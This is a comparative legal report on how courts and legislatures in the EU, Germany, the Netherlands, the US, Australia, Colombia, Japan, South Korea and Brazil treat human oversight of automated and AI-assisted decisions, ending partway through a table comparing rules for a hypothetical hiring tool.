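Japanese officials have long relied on administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), in which an agency asks a business to do something that the agency cannot order it to do. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 makes compliance voluntary and forbids officials from treating anyone unfavourably for refusing.

Businesses have often complied because the same officials controlled something else they needed. In the 1970s, Tokyo officials withheld approval for a block of flats while they urged the developer to settle with the neighbours. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that officials could delay approval while a developer cooperated, but normally not after it had clearly refused. A company that sells hiring software in Japan needs no such approval for its AI, so the ministries have less to withhold. Banks and makers of medical devices, which depend on their regulators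 for licences or approvals, have more reason to comply.

For other companies, the pressure to comply has to come mainly from reputation. The guidelines warn that a business whose efforts society judges inadequate may lose opportunities and find it hard to maintain its value. Under the Act, the government can add to this pressure by investigating cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then advising the businesses involved. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the only sanction as "name and shame". Being named could hurt a well-known bank but would matter much less to an obscure supplier.

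Guidance can also gain legal effects that its writers did not give it. A customer can write the guidelines into a contract, and someone injured by an AI system could cite them in court as evidence of the care a reasonable business takes. The ministries wrote the guidelines with companies, academics and consumers. This makes businesses more likely to accept the guidelines, but it also makes the guidelines more likely to describe what large companies already do.

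Japan also led the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and a voluntary system for reporting on it. About twenty organisations, including Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, had submitted reports by spring 2025. This shows that large Japanese companies will describe their practices without a legal duty to do so, but not how often their staff reject a system's output. Companies with poor practices are also the least likely to volunteer a report.

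Even if Japanese companies oversee AI well, it would be hard to attribute that to the guidelines. A Japanese manufacturer that sells in Europe may build in override controls because of the AI Act, and in the guidelines the ministries tell companies that operate abroad to follow local law. A better test would be to compare how businesses that sell only in Japan oversaw AI before and after the ministries issued the guidelines.

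China and Japan thus make it hard to track oversight by searching for its vocabulary. In China, the search would find binding requirements for "manual intervention", which can mean an editor promoting official news. In Japan, it would find only advice, though a conscientious employer may have someone read every application. Legrand would expect the Chinese result, since the meaning of the words depends on the institutions around them. The Japanese result is a problem for anyone who equates oversight with law. But the employer can stop reading applications whenever it becomes expensive, and nothing in the AI Promotion Act would give a rejected applicant the right to object.

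## How do courts decide whether a human really made the decision?

When the law lets someone object to an automated decision, the organisation may answer that a human made it. A court must then decide whether that is true and whether it matters. The leading cases concern a German credit score, Uber drivers' accounts, a Wisconsin prison sentence, an Australian tax debt and a Colombian judgment that quoted ChatGPT. The courts differed on how much the human had to do, and they accepted very different evidence that the human had done it.

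### The score behind the bank's refusal

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

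In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that producing a score can itself be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The administrative court in Wiesbaden had referred the question to the CJEU after a woman challenged the Hesse data protection authority's rejection of her complaint.

The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Software alone produced the score, and it significantly affected the applicant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

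In the same ruling, the CJEU sided with the regulators who read Article 22 as a ban, calling it a "prohibition in principle". It also held that a national law authorising automated decisions must include at least the safeguards that Article 22 lists for decisions necessary for a contract or based on consent, such as human intervention.

A bank employee's signature therefore does not necessarily make the decision a human one. The result depends on how lenders behave, and the CJEU took its account of that behavior from the Wiesbaden court (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score clearly determines the outcome, but if it refuses 60, its staff may be exercising judgment. The CJEU did not set a threshold.

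Later cases have mostly concerned what the company must explain. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was denied a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, but not to the algorithm itself. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or authority can examine the material in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

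The Wiesbaden court has since ruled that SCHUFA failed to explain the factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) argues that companies can meet such duties to explain only with explainable AI, meaning systems whose results people can trace to reasons. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may take a narrower view. At a hearing in June 2026, its judges indicated that a comprehensive right to information applies only to automated decision-making, according to Ad Hoc News. People denied an explanation would then first have to show how much the lender relied on the score, which is hard without inside information.

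### Uber's review team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to examine the human's work more directly. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them, and the drivers wanted to know what data and reasoning it had used. They were entitled to information about the logic only if the decisions were solely automated. Uber replied that a risk team in Kraków had investigated every case after the software flagged possible fraud.

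On 4 April 2023 the court held that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber had provided no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account. The court also rejected Uber's reliance on trade secrets. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts that three of the four drivers won, while the fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse the request.

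The same court ruled that day on other claims against Uber and its competitor Ola. According to WageIndicator, Ola's drivers had asked about ride allocation, an "earning profile" and a "fraud probability score". The court treated several such processes as automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information in all three cases.

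These rulings gave drivers information but did not restore their accounts. Even the information was slow to arrive. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that a court ruled against Uber again in October 2023 for failing to comply. The group WIE International has now brought a collective claim that goes further, alleging that Uber breaks the ban itself when its software sets drivers' pay and assigns rides without human intervention.

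The most useful part of the Amsterdam approach is that it required Uber to prove its reviewers did something. Only the company had the records, and a driver could hardly have proved what happened in an office in Poland. Records showing that the team had sometimes listened to a driver's objections and restored the account might have changed the result.

### A risk score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied this and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending by comparing a person with groups of other offenders. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether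 someone went to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited "the risk assessment tools", along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check the scores' accuracy. He also objected that the scores described groups instead of individuals and took gender into account.

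The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, such as the number of his previous arrests (12), and argue that the score was wrong. The judge could consider group data as one factor among several. The court also reasoned that including gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

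The court did limit the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live under supervision. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that include the scores must carry written warnings, for example that the scoring method is secret and that some studies raise questions about how it treats minority offenders.

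The ruling's weak point is the evidence that COMPAS did not affect the sentence. At sentencing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. At a later hearing, the same judge said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the scores, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. But someone who has seen a score cannot easily know what they would have decided without it. The Amsterdam court demanded better evidence from Uber. The Wisconsin court's conclusion does have some support, because Loomis's lawyer conceded that the sentence would have been unobjectionable if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

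Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The distinction makes sense in principle, but a judge can satisfy it by writing "considered" instead of "relied on." *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court failed to protect due process.

The judgment itself contains a starting point for a better test. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, so it would be hard to say that a judge who never departed from the scores was only considering them.

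### A tax letter that nobody read

In the Australian case, the person affected wanted the computer's output to count as a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer in Hobart typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115 by 30 January 2015, a figure "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. In May 2016 the office decided to waive only a small part of the interest.

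Pintarich argued that the office had already made its decision in the letter and could not make another. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the first judge disagreed, partly because the letter did not, on its face, record a decision on the interest. On appeal, all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but he lost two to one.

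In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the majority held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. Sending the letter was an outward act, but the officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such mix-ups would be rare.

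Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, reasoning that the officer had the authority and Pintarich had no reason to doubt the letter. If an agency could disown a letter because its officer had meant something else, he reasoned, nobody could safely rely on one. Kerr compared the case to an officer who dictates a letter, gets back a version with a mistake, and signs it without checking. He doubted that such cases would stay rare, and thought the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when software makes many decisions without human thought. Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

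Kerr has the better argument about fairness. In the SCHUFA case, the lack of a human gave the individual a claim, but in *Pintarich* it let the agency avoid being bound by its own letter. The majority's test could sometimes help people, for example by invalidating an unchecked computer-generated demand for money. But if software refused someone a benefit, they might only learn that nobody had decided their application yet. The majority also accepted that its test might not suit every issue.

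Legislatures can avoid the problem by giving computer output legal force. Kerr cited an Australian law on business names that does this. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act similarly permits fully automated administrative acts if another law allows them and the official would have had no discretion.

### The judge who consulted ChatGPT

The mother of an autistic boy in Colombia asked his health insurer to waive fees and pay for his transport to therapy. When this failed, she brought a *tutela*, a fast court procedure for protecting constitutional rights, and won. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld the ruling and included ChatGPT's answers to the judge's questions in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case and asked whether the judge or the software had really decided it, and whether the reasons might rest on invented or biased answers.

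In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional found no breach of due process. Before using ChatGPT, the appeal judge had set out the applicable constitutional rules and a precedent with matching facts, and had concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. The software had therefore not replaced the judge. But the judge had not fully met the court's standards of transparency and responsibility. The court listed twelve principles for judges who use AI, including verification, human control and no substitution of human reasoning, and gave the judiciary's governing council four months to issue guidance.

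A written judgment does not reliably show the order in which the judge reasoned, because a judge could consult ChatGPT first, adopt its answer and write the legal analysis afterwards. Colorado's draft rules suggest that a conclusion recorded before the person saw the output would be stronger evidence. The Colombian judge at least disclosed using ChatGPT. If courts examine only disclosed uses, some judges will not disclose theirs, so the transparency principle may matter more than the other eleven principles.

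Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks who is responsible for an error in such a judgment, the judge who signs it or the developer of the program. Colombia's Supreme Court has since answered a similar question about court filings. In decision AC739-2026, it held that whoever signs and files a document must check any AI-generated content, according to El Cronista's *Es oficial la Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados*. This rule is easier to apply than the test in T-323 because the court doesn't need to determine whether a person or the AI did the reasoning.

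### Was the oversight reasonable?

A patient injured because a doctor trusted faulty software could sue the hospital for negligence. The patient would have to show that the hospital owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the injury as a result. The court would consider whether a human really made the decision as only part of the case.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, analyses reasonable care with the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

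B < P × L

Suppose software marks chest scans as clear, and a careful second look by a radiologist costs $20 per scan. The software misses a serious illness in one scan in 1,000, the radiologist would catch half of these misses, and each miss causes an average loss of $100,000. A second look then prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $50 per scan. Because $50 is more than $20, the hospital is negligent if it skips the check. If the software misses a serious illness in only one scan in 10,000, the expected benefit falls to $5, and skipping the check is reasonable.

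The factor of one half is important. The formula gives no credit for a review that prevents nothing, whether the radiologist clicks "approve" without looking or looks carefully but cannot catch the software's mistakes.

A claim based on a right to human review does not require the same proof as a claim in negligence. Suppose a driver committed fraud, and software closed the account without human involvement. In the EU, the driver may still have a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, since the driver need not show that a reviewer would have decided differently. In negligence, the driver would probably lose, because the lack of a review caused no loss. Even an innocent driver might struggle, since common law courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

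A reviewer with the authority and time to study each scan would probably count as meaningfully involved. But the hospital could still be negligent if it knew that the software often failed on one type of tumour and never told the reviewer.

Htin sees a problem with using the formula this way. Hospitals may buy software precisely because it detects patterns that doctors cannot see, in which case no reasonable effort by the doctor could verify the result. Courts may also blame the overseer for failing at an impossible job. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge".

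Htin would therefore move much of the duty to companies. Those that deploy AI would have to design the overseer's job around what people can do and train staff in how the system fails. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they proved they had followed a recognised standard, such as NIST's AI risk management framework. This rule would help claimants who cannot examine the system, but it might also reward paperwork, since a developer can document every step of a process that still leaves overseers unable to catch mistakes. These are proposals, and American courts would have to develop much of the law themselves.

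### Legal tradition or type of claim?

The cases followed different legal routes, which helps to explain why the courts looked for different things.

| Route | What the court asks | Evidence that mattered | What a successful claimant can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory right (SCHUFA, Uber and Ola) | Did software in effect decide alone? | How often lenders follow the score; what reviewers did | An explanation or human intervention |
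| Administrative legality (*Pintarich*) | Did an authorised official reach and express a conclusion? | The officer's account of his own thinking | A ruling on which decision is valid |
| Due process (*Loomis*, T-323) | Was the procedure fair, with a judge still deciding? | The judge's stated reasons | A new hearing or judgment |
| Negligence | Did the defendant take reasonable care? | The cost of checks and the harm they would prevent | Compensation |

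The results don't consistently follow legal tradition. Claimants in Germany and the Netherlands, which have civil law, did better than those in Wisconsin and Australia, which have common law. But Colombia also has civil law, and its Constitutional Court reasoned much as Wisconsin's Supreme Court did on the same type of claim. Both courts asked whether the judge had independent reasons, found them in the judge's own account, let the decision stand and added warnings for the future.

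Common law judges disagreed in *Pintarich* about whether a decision requires human thought, which also counts against an explanation based on legal tradition. In Ireland, common law judges must follow the SCHUFA ruling because the GDPR applies there. A British court applying the UK's statutory test of "meaningful human involvement" would probably examine a reviewer's work much as the Amsterdam court did.

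The type of claim therefore explains the results better, but the set of cases is small and uneven. None involves a common law court applying a statutory right to human review, or a civil law court facing facts like those in *Pintarich*. The Wisconsin and Colombian results may also be similar because the human in both cases was a judge, and courts may trust judges more than a company like Uber. A due process case about an official who approves whatever the software recommends would help distinguish between the two explanations.

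### Are judges good overseers?

Courts that use AI may soon have to answer this question about their own decisions. Under the EU AI Act, some tools that help judges research and apply the law are high-risk, so courts that deploy them will have to assign competent people to oversee them. Banks (2026) concludes in *Judges-in-the-loop* that this task is too big for the judges who use the tools to handle alone.

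*Loomis* supports that view. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining it, but the court refused the offer over Abrahamson's dissent.

Judges can also misuse a tool they understand. Banks's article discusses selective adherence, people's tendency to follow a system's advice when it matches what they already believe. The judge who sentenced Loomis said that the scores had "reinforced" an assessment based on other factors. The Supreme Court found this reassuring because it meant the scores had not decided the case. But if a judge accepts only the scores that match their own view, the tool mostly makes them more confident, and they are not checking it.

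Judges are better placed to oversee such software than almost anyone else who works with it. They have secure positions and clear authority to reject an output, and they must give reasons that a higher court can review. A junior caseworker usually has much less protection. Judges can also decide badly without software, and the Wisconsin court was worried about sentencing by intuition. Abrahamson's solution was to require judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record whenever they used it.

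That would improve the reasons in individual cases, but some faults are visible only across many cases. When Loomis appealed, Wisconsin had not yet tested whether COMPAS predicted accurately for its own population. A judge could not have found this out from one defendant's file, because it required comparing thousands of scores with what people later did. Banks therefore proposes a different role for judges in oversight, instead of leaving the whole task to whoever is hearing the case.

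## What else has to move with an oversight duty?

Judges in Wisconsin may disregard a COMPAS score, but one justice conceded that the state's Supreme Court did not understand how the software worked. The power to override a machine is of limited use to someone who does not understand it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act therefore relies on other parts of the law, which a legislature can leave out when it copies the article. These are the category that determines which systems need an overseer, the duties to supply information, and the EU's system for checking products.

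A hiring example shows what difference they make. Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks the 500 people who applied to manage a warehouse. A recruiter looks at the ranking, invites the top ten to interviews and rejects the rest. The retailer has filled 100 vacancies this way over the past year, and the recruiter has changed the software's top ten only twice.

### Which systems need an overseer?

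In the EU, the retailer's software is high-risk because Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, includes recruitment. The list covers eight areas, from biometrics and critical infrastructure to border control and the courts. AI can also be high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety check under other EU laws, such as certain medical devices, or if it helps keep such a product safe.

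A provider can take a listed system out of the category if it poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs, which the law firm Paul, Weiss sets out:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a job offer;
- detecting patterns in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews the result;
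- preparing for a later assessment, for instance by translating CVs.

The retailer's supplier cannot use this exception, even with a recruiter involved, because it never covers systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification also treat an AI agent as a whole, so a supplier could not avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a hiring agent into harmless steps. It also could not rely on a clause in its terms of service that forbids high-risk uses if its marketing suggests those uses.

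Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have dropped the registration requirement, but the Council and the European Parliament kept it in a simpler form, so authorities can still see who has claimed the exception.

South Korea's list also includes hiring, but the ministry's guidelines add a test of how serious the system's effects are. Eichen, in an article for the IAPP, and the lawyer Lee Keun-woo both think a system is more likely to count as high-impact if a person only rubber-stamps its output, so on their view the retailer's tool probably qualifies. Park's reading would exclude the tool because a person takes part in the decision.

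The Korean test is also hard to apply because suppliers must assess the tool and document the result before deployment, when nobody knows how carefully the recruiter will check the rankings. That depends on the retailer, which has no oversight duty under the guidelines and need not tell the supplier if its recruiter stops checking. A supplier can ask the ministry to confirm the tool's status, but the reply does not bind a court.

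Kaminski and Selbst, discussing the EU's exceptions in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, cite a warning by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that companies may keep a human in the loop to avoid stricter rules. The warning applies more strongly to the Korean guidelines, because the Korean test can depend on what a person appears to do, while the EU's exceptions depend mainly on what the software does.

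Brazil's jurists copied much of the EU list in their 2023 draft, including the detailed entry on employment. The table compares the three.

| | EU | South Korea | Brazil, jurists' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring | Judgments with a significant effect on rights, such as in hiring | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring |
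| Education | All levels, including vocational training | Evaluation of pupils up to secondary school | Access to education and assessment of students |
| Health | Mostly through product safety law | Medical devices and health care | Health applications |
| Vehicles | Through vehicle safety law | Transport | Driverless vehicles |
| Border control | Listed | Not named, but a general entry on public decisions could cover it | Listed |
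| Who can add to the list | The Commission | The government, by presidential decree | The supervisory authority |

The differences over health and vehicles come from the structure of the laws. The EU defines part of its high-risk category by reference to more than a dozen EU product safety laws, and that reference has no effect in a country without those laws. Brazil and South Korea therefore named the products directly. South Korea also linked medical devices to one of its own laws. Eichen notes that their high-impact status depends on how the Digital Medical Products Act classifies them.

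The lists also show which industries had influence. Before Brazil's Senate voted in December 2024, senators removed the algorithms social media platforms use to recommend content from the high-risk list. Removing an entry is an easy way to end the oversight duty for a system, because the article on oversight doesn't have to change.

### What must the maker explain, and to whom?

The recruiter cannot spot a bad ranking without knowing what the software considers and where it tends to fail. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, known limitations and oversight measures. The recruiter might learn from these instructions that the software is less reliable for people with long career breaks.

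Applicants have separate rights. The retailer must tell them that it uses the system, and under Article 86 they can ask for an explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person signed, so the recruiter's approval does not remove this right. Kaminski and Selbst call this right the only explicit individual remedy in the Act.

It is unclear how much an explanation must reveal. A court in Sofia asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 86 allows it to demand the source code and algorithm behind a customer's automated mobile phone bills. It also asked whether a judge must be able to review such bills. A phone bill is unlikely to count as a high-risk decision, so the answer may not settle much about hiring.

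South Korea divides the work between two businesses. The developer documents how the system works and builds in the technical means to explain it. The business that sells the service plans who will receive explanations, when and how, and publishes the main points. But the explanations are for users, and under the ministry's interpretation the retailer is the user. The Korean Act also requires advance notice that a service uses AI. Suppliers can give this notice in a manual or terms of service, which a rejected applicant would have no reason to read.

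The Korean duty to explain results applies only as far as is "technically feasible". If the software is a large language model, the supplier can argue that nobody can reliably trace why it ranked one applicant 12th and another 212th. The duty is therefore weakest for the systems that are hardest to understand. The basic requirement in Article 13 of the EU AI Act has no such limit. A hiring system whose output nobody can interpret should not be on the EU market, though the Act's wording, "sufficiently transparent", leaves the supplier some room to argue.

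Japan's business guidelines similarly ask companies to provide information only where necessary and technically possible, and only to a reasonable extent. Brazil's jurists, by contrast, would have let people ask how much the software contributed to a decision and receive an answer within 15 days. That would help an applicant whom the recruiter nominally rejected, because an honest answer would mention the 98 unchanged lists.

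Trade secrets limit explanations in a different way, since the supplier knows the answer but won't give it. The Brazilian Senate's text protects trade secrets in explanations, California lets businesses leave them out of their notices, and the Korean decree lets companies withhold them from published summaries. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in the Dun & Bradstreet case that a court or authority can examine secret material in private. A country that copies the trade secret exception also needs someone with the power to examine what is withheld.

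### How the EU checks products

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act takes its model from product safety law, a choice that *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* examines. Toys, lifts and machines already go through the same process, which works in six steps:

1. The law states a requirement in general terms, such as that people can "effectively" oversee a system.
2. The Commission asks European standards organisations to work out how to meet it. For the AI Act these are CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose joint committee brings together experts from industry, academia and society.
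3. The Commission reviews the finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A system that follows the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have the burden of proving that the product breaks the law.
5. Before selling the system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements.
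6. National market surveillance authorities inspect systems already on sale. They can demand documents and order a provider to correct or withdraw a product.

For hiring software, the provider does the fifth step itself. Only some biometric systems on the Annex III list need an outside assessor, and their providers can avoid this by following harmonised standards. European data protection authorities asked for independent assessment of high-risk systems but did not get it. The retailer's supplier will therefore judge whether its own product allows effective oversight, and no official has to examine the product before it is used on applicants.

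### How far has the oversight standard got?

CEN and CENELEC have drafted but not finished a standard on human oversight. AESIA, the Spanish regulator, wrote its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) to help companies in the meantime. In December 2025, the guideline still referred to a combined draft on logging, transparency and oversight. Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted public comments until 7 October.

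CEN and CENELEC must still publish the final version, and the Commission must then cite it in the Official Journal. A related standard, the first to support the AI Act, gained legal effect about eleven weeks after its release was announced. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the release on 30 July, and the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider manages quality across its organisation but does not settle what an overseer must be able to do.

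To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that they could skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the public consultation went well, and deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this with the oversight standard, a weakness pointed out in September 2026 may not be fixed until after providers have built products around the standard.

CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several of the AI standards may not arrive before April 2027. The duties for hiring software apply from 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, and the Commission is drafting guidelines as a fallback. A provider that starts redesigning its interface after April would have under eight months before the duties apply.

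DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) goes into far more detail than Article 14. It lists clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when the overseer is overloaded, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. It also has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state.

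One clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 requires. A supplier could insert deliberately bad rankings and count how many recruiters notice. A demanding test could show that the retailer's way of working is unsafe before anyone loses a job, but a supplier could pass a weak test with a short questionnaire.

Even a standard written for providers can affect the retailer. The German engineering association VDE expected the earlier combined draft to cover what the instructions for use should say about overseers' competence. Deployers must follow those instructions, so a supplier could require two days of training for recruiters. A country that copied Article 14 in 2023 or 2025 could not have copied the standard too, because it did not yet exist.

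### Hard law around a soft interior

Kaminski and Selbst describe the AI Act as a "legal exoskeleton", a shell of hard law around a softer interior. The shell is a regulation that binds companies directly, with large fines for breaking it. The requirements inside are so general that a provider can't be sure whether it complies. Providers want certainty, so they will follow voluntary standards written by private standards bodies, and these standards will become the law in practice. How much the Act demands will therefore depend heavily on those bodies.

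They think this could make the Act quite permissive, and find it "downright bizarre" to let such bodies make decisions about fundamental rights. Acceptable unfairness in hiring can't be measured the way an engineer can measure whether a lift stops between floors. Companies with staff to spare for committee work are also likely to have more say than job applicants.

Kaminski and Selbst also acknowledge several safeguards. Public authorities are more involved in standard-setting in the EU than in the US. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing those at issue. The Commission can reject an inadequate standard and write its own specifications, although it has less reason than a court to do so on human rights grounds.

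A recent decision supports the defenders of the process. After a complaint from a non-governmental organisation, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded on 25 November that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision answers part of the complaint about legitimacy, but it can't show whether the oversight standard will protect applicants, because nobody has approved one yet.

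Other countries can also influence the EU through standards. Trade rules push Europe to take account of international standards, which the United States and China are both active in writing. The international bodies ISO and IEC have a draft on human oversight, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). South Korea's ministry already drew on an American risk framework for its guidelines, so Korean and European practice could converge more through shared technical documents than through copied legal articles.

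### What a country gets if it copies only the articles

Kaminski and Selbst warn that the AI Act "is not well-designed to be exported". Their analysis suggests this is because the Act depends on institutions that few other places have and relies on other EU laws for individual rights. In their account, product safety was defensible as the main approach partly because people harmed by an AI system could seek redress under other laws, mostly the GDPR. A country that copied the Act without having a strong data protection law would get the product rules but not the rights meant to accompany them.

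If such a country adopted Articles 14 and 26 word for word, the retailer's supplier would have to make "effective" oversight possible, with no agreed test of what that means. It would probably decide that a button marked "change ranking" was enough. It would gain no presumption of conformity by doing more, and unless the country also trained inspectors, probably nobody would ask how often recruiters pressed the button. A court might eventually decide whether the button was enough, if an applicant found out about the software and had a right to sue.

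Countries that adopt an oversight duty can build substitutes for what supported it elsewhere, as South Korea did with its notice and guidelines. In the EU, providers of hiring software also check themselves before launch, so South Korea's lack of an outside check makes it less different from the EU than it might seem. South Korea's substitute is weaker mainly because businesses may ignore the guidelines, while an EU provider that rejects the standard must still meet the underlying requirement.

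The argument about exporting the Act holds even if the European standards turn out to be demanding. Such standards would make the Act work better in Europe, but a foreign copy of the articles would then leave out more of what makes them work. If the standards are vague, Kaminski and Selbst will have been right to worry about the Act itself.

### The hiring tool under five sets of rules

Under the EU rules that apply from December 2027, the supplier and the retailer would not breach their oversight duties just because the recruiter accepted 98 lists out of 100, since the software may be good. But an inspector would have reason to ask whether the recruiter had the time, training and authority to disagree. The GDPR already applies, and after the SCHUFA ruling an applicant could argue that the ranking is itself an automated decision because the retailer "draws strongly" on it, even if the recruiter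 approves it.

In South Korea, the same 98 lists help place the tool in the high-impact category, but the resulting duties fall on the suppliers. The developer sets criteria for human intervention and builds in an emergency stop. The reseller must keep the ability to pause the system, give the responsible staff override controls, and train users such as the recruiter. Eichen points out that the reseller can adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, but must handle human oversight itself.

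Colorado requires oversight only after the retailer has rejected someone. The recruiter saw the ranking and followed it, so the draft rules presume that the ranking materially influenced the rejection, and the retailer has little evidence to the contrary. If 25 of the 490 rejected applicants ask for a review and each review takes an hour, the retailer needs about three working days per vacancy. It could argue that this much work is not commercially reasonable, but a large retailer would find that harder to prove than a small shop would.

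In California, the result depends on whether the retailer claims that its recruiter analyses the rankings. If it does, it will treat the software as outside the rules. If it accepts that the recruiter's glance is not analysis, it must notify applicants before using the tool, though they may still not get a human reviewer because of the exception for job assessments.

In Japan, the retailer has only the guidelines' advice to follow. It might ask the recruiter to read a sample of low-ranked applications to protect its reputation, but it could also change nothing.

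| Rules | Who must oversee | When | With what information | Under what sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | The retailer appoints an overseer; the supplier makes oversight possible | While the tool is in use | Instructions for the recruiter; notice and an explanation on request for applicants | Order to correct or withdraw the tool; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
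| South Korea, since January 2026 | The developer and the reseller, if the tool is high-impact | During development and operation | Explanations for the retailer, where technically feasible | Order to correct or stop, then a fine of up to 30 million won, with at least a year's grace |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | A trained reviewer whom the retailer designates | After a rejection, on request and if commercially reasonable | Primary evidence and the developer's documents for the reviewer; notice within 30 days for applicants | Action by the attorney general, normally after 60 days to correct the violation |
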